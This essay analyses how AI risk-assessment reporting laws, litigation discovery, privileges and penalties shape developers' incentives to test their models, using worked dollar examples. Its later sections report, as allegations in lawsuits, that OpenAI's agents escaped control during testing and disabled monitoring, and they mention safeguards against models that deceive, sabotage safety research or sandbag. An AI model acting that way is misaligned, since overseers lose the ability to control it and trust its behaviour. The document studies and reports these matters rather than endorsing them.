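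This example of their simplest case uses invented numbers. Suppose a firm earns (10 − h)²/4 million dollars when customers expect harm h, and the product's actual harm is equally likely to be 2 or 6. Under a mandate, customers assume that an untested product has the average harm of 4, so the firm earns $9 million. A firm that tests earns $16 million after a good result and $4 million after a bad one, or $10 million on average, so the test is worth $1 million.

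If disclosure is voluntary and half the firms test, those with bad results stay silent. A third of the silent firms have bad results, and customers assume an average harm of about 4.7 for all silent firms. A silent firm earns about $7.1 million. A firm that tests earns $16 million if the result is good and $7.1 million if it is bad, an average of about $11.6 million, so the test is worth about $4.4 million. A firm whose test costs $3 million would run it only if it could hide a bad result.

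The theoretical case against mandates is weaker than it first looks. Under voluntary disclosure, firms run extra tests but share the results with customers only when they are good. Polinsky and Shavell show that society can be better off under either mandatory or voluntary disclosure, and they could not find a simple condition for telling which. In their model, testing remains valuable to a firm even under a mandate, because knowing its product's risk helps it set a better price. They add that if the government could perfectly control how much firms investigate, requiring disclosure would clearly be desirable.

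Polinsky and Shavell's model differs from the AI case in ways that have opposing implications. Firms in the model can't use what they learn to make the product safer, which is probably a developer's best reason to test. But the harm in the model falls on customers, who react by buying less, whereas an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from the developer. Polinsky and Shavell also find that disclosure rules stop mattering when firms must pay for all the harm they cause, but this offers little reassurance about AI because no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

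### Which laws require an assessment

The three state laws require developers to report assessments, but largely leave the amount of assessment to each developer's safety framework. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws "essentially a national framework", so this gap is nearly national.

| Law | Duty to assess catastrophic risk | Minimum content of an assessment |
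|---|---|---|
| **California** | Indirect: the developer must describe its approach in a framework and follow it | Whatever the framework promises |
| **New York** | Indirect, but the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles the subject | Whatever the framework promises |
| **Illinois** | Indirect, with a yearly outside audit from 2028 | Whatever the framework promises |
| **EU** | Direct: the AI Act requires evaluation of models with systemic risk, including adversarial testing | For signatories of the Code, "state-of-the-art" tests |

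Under SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, the model report must summarize assessments "conducted pursuant to" the framework. If a developer promises in its framework to make 200 attempts against its safeguards before each release, it breaks the law by making only 20, but 20 might comply if it promises "appropriate testing". The framework must cover how the developer approaches assessing dangerous capabilities, and a court could well hold that a developer can't describe its approach to assessments it never does. But the statute doesn't indicate how much assessment is enough.

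A developer can also change the commitments in its framework. It has to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the same rule in Illinois. Readers could therefore see that a developer had replaced a demanding test with an easy one, but they couldn't stop the change and might not learn of it until a month later.

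The duty is even looser for internal use, where California requires only summaries of whatever assessments a developer makes. Illinois also requires periodic summaries, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). A developer that committed in its framework to one brief review a year would have very little to summarize in the other three quarters.

California's legislature seems to have chosen this arrangement knowingly. The Assembly analysis calls SB 53 a "very light-touch approach", and according to the statute's findings, safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care", which the law doesn't define. Illinois's auditors will add a check on whether developers keep their promises, but they will have no statutory standard for judging whether those promises were adequate.

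The penalties are also small compared with the cost of a serious test. In the worked example, California's maximum of $1 million for one violation would be enough to make the developer run the weak test if its framework promised a test and the penalty was certain. Even with a minimum standard, the developer wouldn't pay for the rigorous test, because it would cost $2 million and skipping it would cost $1 million. New York's and Illinois's maximum of $3 million for repeat violations would be enough to make the developer run the rigorous test if the chance of paying the penalty were above two in three. A European fine of €600 million would be enough at a chance of less than 1 percent.

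### What a minimum standard could say

Regulators in other industries set minimum tests, but a company can pass them and still know nothing about related dangers. As Polinsky and Shavell note, American bicycle makers must test brakes for a rider who weighs 150 pounds but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic.

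An AI standard could avoid some of this by specifying how likely a test must be to find a problem and leaving the method to the developer. For example, it could require enough attempts to have a 95 percent chance of catching a weakness that lets one attempt in 20 succeed. If the attempts are independent, that takes 59, since the chance that all 59 miss the weakness is 0.95^59, or just under 0.05. Catching a weakness that lets one attempt in 100 succeed would take 299, and the developer's 20 attempts would be too few in either case.

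Counting attempts isn't enough, because 299 clumsy attempts may find less than 20 good ones would. The standard would also have to cover the testers' skill, their time and whether they may use the best known methods of attack. Each addition makes the standard harder to satisfy with a token effort, but also more likely to go out of date.

A reporting duty should probably also cover the form of the result. Peter DeMarzo, Ilan Kremer and Andrzej Skrzypacz show in *Test Design* (2019) that sellers who choose their own tests tend to favor simple pass-fail tests. A planner could give buyers better information, and waste less money on testing, by raising the standard for a pass. An AI developer might report only that its model stayed below a threshold it had set itself. A stricter common threshold would make a pass more informative, and a duty to publish the score would let readers see how close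 the model came to the threshold.

Arnold and Llerena would combine minimum requirements with more lenient treatment of test findings. They suggest letting companies anonymize and aggregate reports, so that governments get the information "without punishing anyone for proactively uncovering issues". In the worked example, this lowers the $40 million. Anonymizing would work better for routine findings than for a spectacular one, which readers could easily trace to its source. They also want agencies to have limited power to write detailed rules. A testing standard would need this, since a legislature could hardly amend a statute whenever attackers found a new technique.

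### Does the ban on misleading statements reward silence?

Soon after Newsom signed SB 53, people discussing the online explainer *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* disagreed about whether the law's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk would make companies say less.

One commenter argued that companies would have a reason to avoid discussing catastrophic risk if any statement about it might turn out to be unlawful. Someone replied that the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, and that it would probably be hard to prove in court that a statement didn't qualify. The first commenter thought silence was still safer, particularly for a company representative whose opinions differed from the prevailing view.

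A participant called tlevin answered that companies can't stay silent, because the law makes them publish their frameworks and summaries of their assessments. The critic accepted this for the required documents but not for podcasts and blog posts, which are voluntary. By the end, tlevin agreed that the incentive exists, but expected the clause to do more good than harm if the required reports were detailed enough, which would depend on how California implemented the law.

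The critic is right that the clause gives a nervous lawyer another reason to cancel an interview, but it creates much more legal risk for executives who give false reassurance than for those who voice sincere concern. If an executive says that a future model might be very dangerous, that is an opinion, and an attorney general would struggle to prove it false. It would be easier to prove a false statement by an executive who said that the safeguards stop practically every attack after reading that 10 of 200 attempts succeeded.

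The good-faith exception gives some protection to developers that know less about their safeguards' weaknesses, a side effect the commenters didn't discuss. A developer that made only 20 attempts to get past its safeguards and saw them all fail can sincerely say that it knows of no way past them, while one that made 200 and found a way can't. The requirement that a statement also be reasonable limits this protection, since a court might find it unreasonable to praise safeguards after so little testing. The strength of that limit will depend on whether courts have an accepted idea of adequate testing, so a minimum standard would help here as well.

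The clause may also encourage developers to keep the required reports vague. A plaintiff or an official can check each figure in a report but would struggle to disprove a statement like "We tested extensively." A rule that made certain figures compulsory would stop developers from leaving them out.

### Whether developers test less than before

Safety reports were often uninformative before any of the state laws took effect. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) reviewed what companies had published by about March 2025 to see whether each had reported tests of its model both without safeguards and with them. Tests without safeguards show what the model could do for someone who steals it or gets past its defenses, while tests with safeguards show whether those defenses work.

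Reporting test results only with safeguards or only without them can mislead readers. Suppose a model answers 60 percent of a set of dangerous questions without safeguards and 2 percent with them. Readers who see only the 2 percent figure can't tell whether the model doesn't know the answers or refuses to give them. If it refuses, an attacker with a good technique may get it to answer 60 percent. Readers who see only the 60 percent figure can't tell whether the public version is safe to release.

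Of the companies reviewed, OpenAI did best, with detailed comparisons of its o1 model with and without safeguards. Google reported tests of dangerous capabilities in Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards, and said the model refused more often than earlier ones but gave no rate. At the time, Google also let customers retrain the model on any data they liked, which made the safeguards easy to remove. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but didn't specify how low the refusal rate was or report how the models performed with safeguards.

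Meta publicly described its tests for the same risks in Llama 3.1 in a single sentence, which said it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" in what malicious users could do. Readers couldn't tell which version Meta had tested. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model contained no safety evaluation. Outside evaluators didn't provide the missing information, since they mostly tested models with the safeguards on, possibly because they had no access to any other version.

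Bowen and colleagues were arguing for a reporting mandate, so they had some reason to stress the gaps, but anyone can check their examples against the published reports. The omissions weren't all self-serving, since Anthropic left out the results that would probably have looked better. SB 53 was not yet law, so its reporting duties can't have caused the omissions, and the review is best used as a baseline.

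SB 53 might not have fixed these reports, because it doesn't say which version of the model a developer must test. The second draft of the EU Code required developers to compare the risk with and without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues go further and want companies to give both sets of results to approved government bodies. They also want all companies to define a model without safeguards as one that refuses nothing.

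No published work seems to compare how much developers tested before and after the mandates, and the indirect evidence conflicts. The Transparency Index's average score fell in 2025, but this is weak evidence that testing declined, because most of the index doesn't cover safety tests. Several developers published fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached. This suggests more testing but doesn't prove it, though SB 53 does let the state enforce the promises in those frameworks.

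A proper comparison would follow the same developers over several years and record how many attempts they made, how long the testers had and which versions they tested. It would still be hard to interpret, because models have become much more capable and developers would have changed their tests anyway. Comparing covered firms with exempt ones wouldn't help much because so few companies train frontier models. The reports are also poor evidence about skipped tests, since companies seldom list the tests they chose not to run.

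### Firms' own reasons to test

The argument that reporting duties will do little damage to risk assessment is that developers test mainly for their own purposes. A developer needs to know whether a model can help with a cyberattack before it decides who may use the model and how closely to guard the weights. Many of these tests also measure abilities it wants to sell. A company whose product contributed to a disaster would lose far more than it could save on testing.

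To reflect all this, the worked example can use a higher value for finding a flaw early. If that value is $100 million instead of $50 million, a discovery is still worth $60 million after the $40 million cost of disclosure. The rigorous test then gains $8 million on average, so no penalty or minimum standard is needed to encourage it. The higher value is probably more realistic than the original for the most important tests before a major release. Developers also can't easily skip those tests unnoticed, because customers and rivals now expect the results.

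Developers have less private incentive to assess risk where most of the harm would fall on outsiders, or where nobody outside would notice that a test was missing. Both conditions apply to assessments of internal use and to follow-up checks, such as another week of attacks on safeguards that have held so far, or a search of old test records for missed incidents. A manager can skip this work without appearing negligent, and the prospect of having to report the results may be enough reason to do so.

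Anthropic's review of its own test runs in July 2026 was a search of this kind, and the company published what it found, so fear of disclosure doesn't always stop a developer from searching. But OpenAI's break-in had just made the question urgent, and members of Congress responded to Anthropic's disclosure with a long letter. Another developer deciding whether to search its own records will have seen that letter, and none of the three state laws clearly requires it to do so.

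## Candid assessments as evidence in court

A developer that records a weakness in its model risks having a plaintiff's lawyer read the record to a jury. It can reduce that risk by testing less or by writing down less of what it finds.

### How an internal test reaches a courtroom

Suppose an attacker gets past the safeguards that failed the test described earlier and hurts several people, who sue the developer. Before trial, American courts let each side demand relevant documents from the other, a process called *discovery*. The plaintiffs could ask for the log of the 200 attempts, the testers' messages about the 10 successes, and the minutes of the meeting that approved the release. The developer could withhold its requests for legal advice (under attorney-client privilege) and material it prepared because it expected a lawsuit (under work-product protection), but neither protection usually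 covers a routine safety test.

Plaintiffs normally get discovery only after filing a complaint, which a judge can dismiss if it is weak. Until then, they mostly have to rely on public sources, such as company reports, interviews and blog posts. An attorney general, however, can subpoena documents before suing. The state laws exempt many reports from public-records requests, but a plaintiff can still ask the developer for its own copy in discovery.

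These documents matter because they show what the company knew. A company that didn't know about a danger can still be negligent if it should have found it. But to win *punitive damages*, which punish the defendant beyond compensating the victim, a plaintiff in California typically has to prove that the company consciously disregarded other people's safety. A developer has supplied part of that proof if it made 200 attempts and released the model with some weaknesses unfixed, but not if it made 20 attempts and all of them failed.

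### What the lawsuits of 2026 quote

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026), the nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models.

*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), whose lead plaintiff is Irreplaceable Education Fund, bases much of its argument on the AI companies' own warnings. The plaintiffs cite an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a roughly 25 percent chance that AI goes "really, really badly". They also quote a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity" and remarks that Sam Altman made in early 2015, before OpenAI existed. The plaintiffs agree with these warnings,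 writing, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

One of the statements they use comes from a securities filing two days earlier, in which Anthropic told investors that an AI catastrophe might do more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. Anthropic could hardly have avoided saying this, because a company that sells shares to the public has to describe its material risks, and investors can sue it for leaving one out.

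The suit shows that plaintiffs will use a company's candid statements against it, but it provides less evidence about testing. An executive's guess about the end of the world is not a risk assessment, and a developer could stop giving interviews without changing how it tests. No court has yet decided whether such warnings help prove that a company acted unlawfully.

The eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI on October 14 relied mostly on the company's reassurances as evidence. Their main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states cite an unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research and the age ratings it claimed for its app. They also cite its admissions about the Hugging Face break-in, and Iowa added a separate claim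 over its testing of autonomous agents. The eight states share the same lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, so they can cite the same OpenAI statement in eight courts.

California's own suit, filed on November 16, uses what OpenAI told the state. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Rob Bonta discloses that OpenAI had recently admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation, saying it answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

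*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also used two of OpenAI's publications. In one, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. In the other, it found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the state was singling the company out for a problem every major lab had identified, and pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published since July.

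That reply has some merit. Bonta could quote those findings only because OpenAI had published them. But he would very likely have sued over Hugging Face without them. His central claim is that OpenAI's promises about safety didn't match its conduct, and he also alleges that it broke its own internal policies. A cautious lawyer could conclude from these claims that a developer should promise less and write vaguer policies. The lawyer might also notice that the figure of 80 came from answering a regulator's questions.

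### Do juries punish companies for weighing risks?

Car companies have faced this kind of evidence for decades. In 1973 an engineer estimated for General Motors (GM) that preventing deaths from fuel fires was worth about $2.20 per new car, valuing each life at $200,000. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury saw his memo in a case about six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. The plaintiffs said moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 a car, and the jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages.

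Chrysler had lost a similar case over a minivan's door latch. In *Corporate risk analysis* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi asked whether juries in such cases were punishing companies for their decisions or for analyzing the risks at all.

*Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) reports an experiment in which 489 people eligible for jury service were each given one of several accounts of a fatal defect in a car's electrical system. In the main versions, the company could have prevented ten expected deaths for $40 million, or $400 a car, but chose not to. A court had already awarded compensation, and each participant decided whether to add punitive damages and how much. The versions differed in whether the company had compared the cost with the lives at stake, and in how highly it had valued a life. The paper also reports the results of a follow-up with 206 people.

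| What the company had done | Share favoring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| **No analysis** | 85% | $1 million |
| **Analysis valuing a life at $800,000, as courts did** | About the same | $3.5 million |
| **Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, as the safety regulator did** | No lower | $10 million |
| **Follow-up: an engineer's analysis that the company ignored** | 89% | $3 million |
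| **Follow-up: analysis, with an account of other safety improvements it had led to** | 76% | $1 million |

Companies that had weighed the risk were about as likely to face punitive damages as companies that had not, but the typical award against them was several times higher. The company that followed the regulator's method did worst. Viscusi suspects that participants treated the company's $3 million figure as a sum they had to exceed to get the company's attention.

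Robert MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, accepted the findings but questioned their interpretation. He argued that such an experiment can show that a bias exists, but not how large it is in real trials, where jurors deliberate and hear from both sides. He also doubted that hindsight was the cause, since every participant knew the outcome. Many people may think it wrong to trade lives for money, in which case the participants were applying their values rather than making a mistake.

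The comparison is also limited for AI because Viscusi's careful companies knew the size of the risk and decided to leave it. A developer that finds 10 ways past its safeguards and fixes them is much easier to defend. The results apply more directly to the EU Code's model report, in which a developer must explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. An American plaintiff would want that report because it records a decision to accept some danger.

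Viscusi thinks carmakers learned from the verdicts to stop analyzing risk. GM recalled cars with faulty ignition switches in 2014, after 13 documented deaths. Its internal investigation mentioned no systematic safety studies, and the company had instructed employees to avoid words such as "defect". This fits his theory, but a company can have a poor safety culture for many reasons.

The San Francisco suits may never test his findings, because both invoke California's unfair competition law, under which judges rather than juries decide claims. In Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, state judges made fewer errors about risk than the mock jurors. MacCoun thought that advantage might be small.

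### How lawyers change the written record

Companies that have suffered a cyberattack have found ways to investigate it while leaving little written evidence for plaintiffs to obtain. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than sixty lawyers, technical investigators, insurers, regulators and others about these methods. A lawyer hires and supervises the investigators so that their work counts as part of the legal advice and stays confidential. This arrangement is common. CrowdStrike, a large security company, reported that outside lawyers directed 49 percent of its investigations in 2020.

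The lawyers often tell investigators not to recommend improvements, and increasingly ask them not to write a final report. They often limit the investigators' contact with the client's staff and let few employees see the conclusions. They routinely refuse to give insurers, regulators or the police anything in writing. One investigator recalled a company whose lawyer specialized in real estate and didn't understand the technical standards involved.

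To decide whether an investigation was legal work or ordinary business, courts ask who hired and paid the investigators, whom they dealt with and who received the report. Lawyers therefore often insist on investigators who don't know the client's network well, because a firm that already worked there looks like an ordinary contractor.

Even these precautions may fail. *Privilege Under Pressure* (Dissent, 2025) reports that federal courts have narrowed the protection in a series of cases since 2020, and summarizes advice that companies should now assume it won't cover their communications with investigators. That gives companies another reason to put less in writing.

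Documents from before an incident are even harder to protect. National Law Review's *Dicey Application of Legal Privilege in Data Cases* warns that every company has a list of security improvements it hasn't yet made, and that a plaintiff's lawyer can ask why it didn't spend the money on the one that mattered. A lawyer could ask the same question about an AI developer's list of known ways around its safeguards.

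The interviews show that these habits exist and explain why, but they don't show how often the habits lead to a second breach. Not all AI developers have adopted these habits. After the incidents of July 2026, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate and publish what they found. Bonta's suit may make the next developer less willing to do the same.

### A privilege for self-criticism

The most direct remedy would be a rule that keeps a company's frank assessments of itself out of court. A federal court in Washington, D.C. recognized such a rule, called the *self-critical analysis privilege*, in *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), where it protected the minutes of meetings in which doctors reviewed a patient's death. Courts that accept the privilege generally apply it only if the company kept the analysis confidential and if companies would produce fewer such analyses when plaintiffs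 could read them.

Most courts have refused to extend the privilege. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman wanted the minutes of his ship's safety meetings. The Ninth Circuit ruled for him, reasoning that companies already have strong reasons to review safety, including avoiding accidents and lawsuits, and would seldom stop because a plaintiff might see the results. Two years earlier, the Supreme Court had declined to create a comparable privilege for universities' tenure reviews, partly because it thought Congress could better weigh the interests involved.

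An AI developer would find this privilege particularly hard to get in California's state courts. Only the legislature can create a privilege there, as a state appeals court held in *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996). Legislatures have widely done this for doctors by protecting hospital peer review.

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning is persuasive for tests a developer would run anyway, though it is weaker for optional follow-up work that a manager can skip without anyone noticing. But a privilege broad enough to encourage that follow-up work would also cover the ordinary tests, so the injured people in the example would lose their best evidence.

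### Limits on how a report may be used

A use limit can be much narrower, because it can forbid some uses of a document and allow others. Federal courts already follow one such rule, which bars a plaintiff from using a company's repairs after an accident to prove that the company had been negligent. The company therefore needn't fear that fixing a danger will be treated as an admission of fault.

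The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, a federal law from 2022, applies the idea to reporting. Plaintiffs can't obtain or use a company's report to the federal cybersecurity agency, or drafts written solely to prepare it. They can still seek everything else in discovery, including logs and emails the company would have kept anyway. If a state copied this for AI, a developer could describe the 10 successful attempts frankly to officials without giving plaintiffs a summary to use against it, and the injured people could still demand the test log.

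Schwarcz and colleagues propose making an investigation confidential whether or not a lawyer runs it, in exchange for requiring the company to disclose specific technical evidence and analysis. Investigators could then write recommendations freely, and outsiders would still get the facts they need to judge the company's precautions. The protection would begin only after an incident. *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (Route Fifty, 2022) reports that it would not cover earlier security measures. It would therefore do little for a developer deciding whether to test a model before release.

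Viscusi's proposal does cover those earlier assessments. A company that followed the government's method for weighing costs against lives could show its analysis to the jury in its own defense, but the plaintiff couldn't introduce it separately. The company would lose this protection if its analysis had favored a safety measure that it then left out. This condition is the best part of the plan because it stops a company from using the protection to hide a warning it ignored.

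The plan would be hard to apply to AI. Road-safety regulators have crash statistics and an official value for a life saved, but there is no agreed way to estimate the chance that a model will help start an epidemic. A developer could make almost any precaution look too expensive by choosing a low enough probability.

### Anonymous reports and lower penalties

In December 1974 a TWA jet flew into a mountain near Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. Its crew had misunderstood their permission to approach. About six weeks earlier a United crew had made much the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. They told United, which warned its own pilots but not TWA's.

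The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a reporting program, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System removes names and other identifying details before sharing a report. The FAA may not use reports against the people who filed them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it will generally waive the penalty for a pilot who filed a report within 10 days, provided the violation was inadvertent and the pilot had a clean record for the previous five years.

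The system has received more than two million reports, which is good evidence that people will describe their mistakes when they feel safe doing so. That total doesn't show how many accidents the reports prevented, and it can't show how common a mistake is, because pilots choose what to report.

There are too few large AI developers for anonymity to protect them well. An AI reporting system might work better if it collected reports from individual engineers and testers, as aviation does from pilots and mechanics. Thousands of engineers and testers work in AI, and they often know about a near miss before their company's lawyers do.

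Environmental regulators have tried reducing penalties instead. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a policy in 1995, revised in 2000, for companies that find a violation, report it within 21 days and fix it promptly. If a company found the violation in a systematic audit, it can avoid the entire part of the fine based on the violation's seriousness. If it found the violation by chance, that part can be reduced by 75 percent. The EPA can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the law, and the policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm. Many states went further and passed laws that made audits privileged or gave companies immunity for violations they reported.

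The evidence on these policies is mixed. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in *Coerced Confessions* (2008) that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if they had immunity, and also if they had recently faced an inspection or other enforcement. Leniency apparently works better when a company thinks it might otherwise get caught. But Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) that the violations companies reported under the EPA's policy tended to be minor, often lapses in paperwork, compared with those the agency found itself.

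Lower penalties would change little under the American AI laws, because the penalties are already small. If disclosing a flaw costs a developer $40 million, waiving California's maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation would still leave the developer far worse off than if it had never looked for the flaw. In Europe, the same developer might face a fine of hundreds of millions of euros, so a 75 percent reduction would save it a great deal.

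### Safe harbors in exchange for disclosure

Two American bills would have offered protection from lawsuits to developers that publish enough about their models. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the federal RISE Act in June 2025. It covers mistakes made when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use an AI system in their work. The developer would be immune from the resulting civil claims if it had published a model card and the instructions that shape the model's behavior, kept both up to date and not acted recklessly. The bill has not become law, and as Swenson reported in November 2026, Congress has stopped short of regulating AI.

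Illinois's SB 3444 would have gone further by protecting developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did $1 billion in property damage, if they had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The state enacted SB 315 instead.

The RISE Act's exchange of legal protection for disclosure makes some sense for professional tools, because a doctor who knows a model's limits can check its answers, but the victims of a catastrophe can't protect themselves by reading a model card. SB 3444 would also have protected a developer for publishing a report, even if no rigorous test supported it.

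*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a safe harbor for outside evaluators rather than developers. It would let researchers look for flaws without fear of legal trouble, and it would not reduce victims' rights.

### Protecting candor without protecting negligence

These protections can shield careless companies and deprive victims of the proof they need. This objection is serious because a test log may be the only evidence that a developer knew about a danger. A protection may also weaken the developer's incentive to test, depending on which of the developer's costs it removes.

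The rigorous test in the earlier example cost $4 million and had a 20 percent chance of finding a flaw worth $50 million to catch early. It lost $2 million on average because disclosing the flaw cost $40 million. Suppose half of that $40 million comes from lawsuits that quote the disclosure, and a use limit prevents those lawsuits. Disclosure then costs $20 million, and the test gains 0.2 × (50 − 20) − 4 = $2 million on average.

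Immunity also weakens the incentive to find flaws early, because developers do so partly to avoid paying the people a flaw would hurt. If those payments account for half of the $50 million, immunity reduces the value of finding the flaw to $25 million.

| Rule (average result for the developer, in millions of dollars) | Value of finding the flaw | Cost of disclosing it | Rigorous test | Weak test |
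|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 50 | 40 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Use limit on the report | 50 | 20 | **+2** | +0.5 |
| Use limit, plus immunity from victims' claims | 25 | 20 | −3 | −0.75 |

With immunity, the developer is best off running no test, and it has less incentive to run the rigorous test than it would with no protection. A law could avoid this by granting immunity only to developers that run the rigorous test, but it would have to define what counts as rigorous.

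A legislature that wants candid assessments should therefore restrict how plaintiffs may use a report but leave the developer liable for the harm it causes. It can answer most of the objection about proof by leaving the underlying records open to discovery, as the 2022 cyber law does. It can also withdraw the protection from a developer that found a weakness and didn't act on it, a condition that Viscusi and the EPA both impose in some form.

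A use limit also achieves less when plaintiffs can still obtain the records. A developer that knows this has some reason to record less in its test log, and the gain in the example shrinks if the lawsuits go ahead based on the log alone.

The experiments with mock jurors measured only punitive damages, which suggests a possible compromise. A court could let injured people use the test log to prove negligence and collect full compensation, but exclude it from the decision on punitive damages if the developer had reported the weakness promptly and fixed what it reasonably could. In the example of the failed test, victims could still show the jury that 10 of 200 attempts had succeeded to prove negligence, but not to seek punitive damages from a developer that met those conditions.

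## Checking reports and penalizing firms that withhold

Even a developer with no reason to fear lawsuits may leave bad news out of its reports if nobody is likely to notice. A reporting law without checks therefore costs honest developers money and helps their less honest rivals.

### When withholding pays

Suppose two rival developers each find a serious flaw in their own model. Disclosing the flaw would cost a developer $40 million in sales, $15 million of which would go to its rival. Without a reporting law, both stay silent and neither loses anything. If the state enforces a reporting law well, both disclose and each loses a net $25 million. If nobody enforces the law, the honest developer discloses and loses $40 million, while its rival hides its flaw and gains $15 million. The rival also benefits because a mandate makes customers think better of silent firms.

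Withholding is unprofitable only when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is far too low to meet this condition. Even if California caught every violation, the fine alone would deter only developers with less than $1 million to gain. With a 10 percent chance of detection, that threshold would fall to $100,000.

Besides the fine, exposure costs the developer the $40 million in sales after all, and perhaps another $20 million because customers resent the concealment. The table adds each law's maximum fine to that $60 million, counting a euro as a dollar, and shows how likely exposure must be before withholding the flaw becomes unprofitable.

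| Maximum fine | Total loss if exposed, in millions | Chance of exposure needed |
|---|---|---|
| **No fine** | 60 | 67% |
| **California:** $1 million | 61 | 66% |
| **New York and Illinois, later violations:** $3 million | 63 | 63% |
| **EU, for a developer with €20 billion in turnover:** €600 million | 660 | 6% |

California's fine changes the answer by about one percentage point. Nearly all the deterrence comes from bad publicity. The Attorney General could seek a larger fine by counting several violations. A developer that sent the state four misleading quarterly summaries might face $4 million, which is still small compared with $40 million.

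If the chance of exposure were 10 percent, the fine would have to be $340 million. That is half a percent of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $68 billion, and about two thirds for one with $500 million. A fine set as a share of revenue, as in the EU, fits both better, because a smaller company usually has fewer sales to protect. Fines this large would be unreasonable for a late or clumsy report, and they could make a developer more reluctant to look for flaws. A legislature could reserve them for deliberate concealment and put more effort into raising the chance of exposure.

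### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a developer had broken SB 53 came in February 2026, about six weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had just released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's safety framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the framework requires special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards, which would violate SB 53 because the law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

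OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It reads the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" but said it had clarified the meaning in the model report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex. It had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgment that the model lacked long-range autonomy, though it admitted it had no definitive way to measure it.

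The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led the benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no finding or penalty appears to have been made public since.

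Whoever is right, OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and chose the tests that determined whether it applied. The Midas Project could object only because OpenAI had published a fairly specific framework and a detailed model report. Such complaints, like scrutiny of voluntary disclosures, are therefore directed mostly at companies that write clearly.

Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. If they treated safety frameworks the same way, developers would gain less from unclear wording.

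### METR's pilot with four developers

A reviewer who can see a company's internal records can check much more than a watchdog with only public documents. METR tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a pilot that covered February 16 to March 16, 2026. Its subject was the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) sets out the procedure:

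1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was improving.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could publish, and could have any of them removed or made anonymous.
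4. METR wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before the planned publication date but had no right to approve it. METR made minor edits in response to their comments.
5. METR published a statement on redactions. It said that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing else that was important to its conclusions.

The companies could decide which of their secrets appeared, but METR 's conclusions were its own. Under some earlier arrangements, METR had needed a company's approval to publish an evaluation. In the pilot, METR also assessed each company as a whole instead of one model, so it didn't have to wait for a model release.

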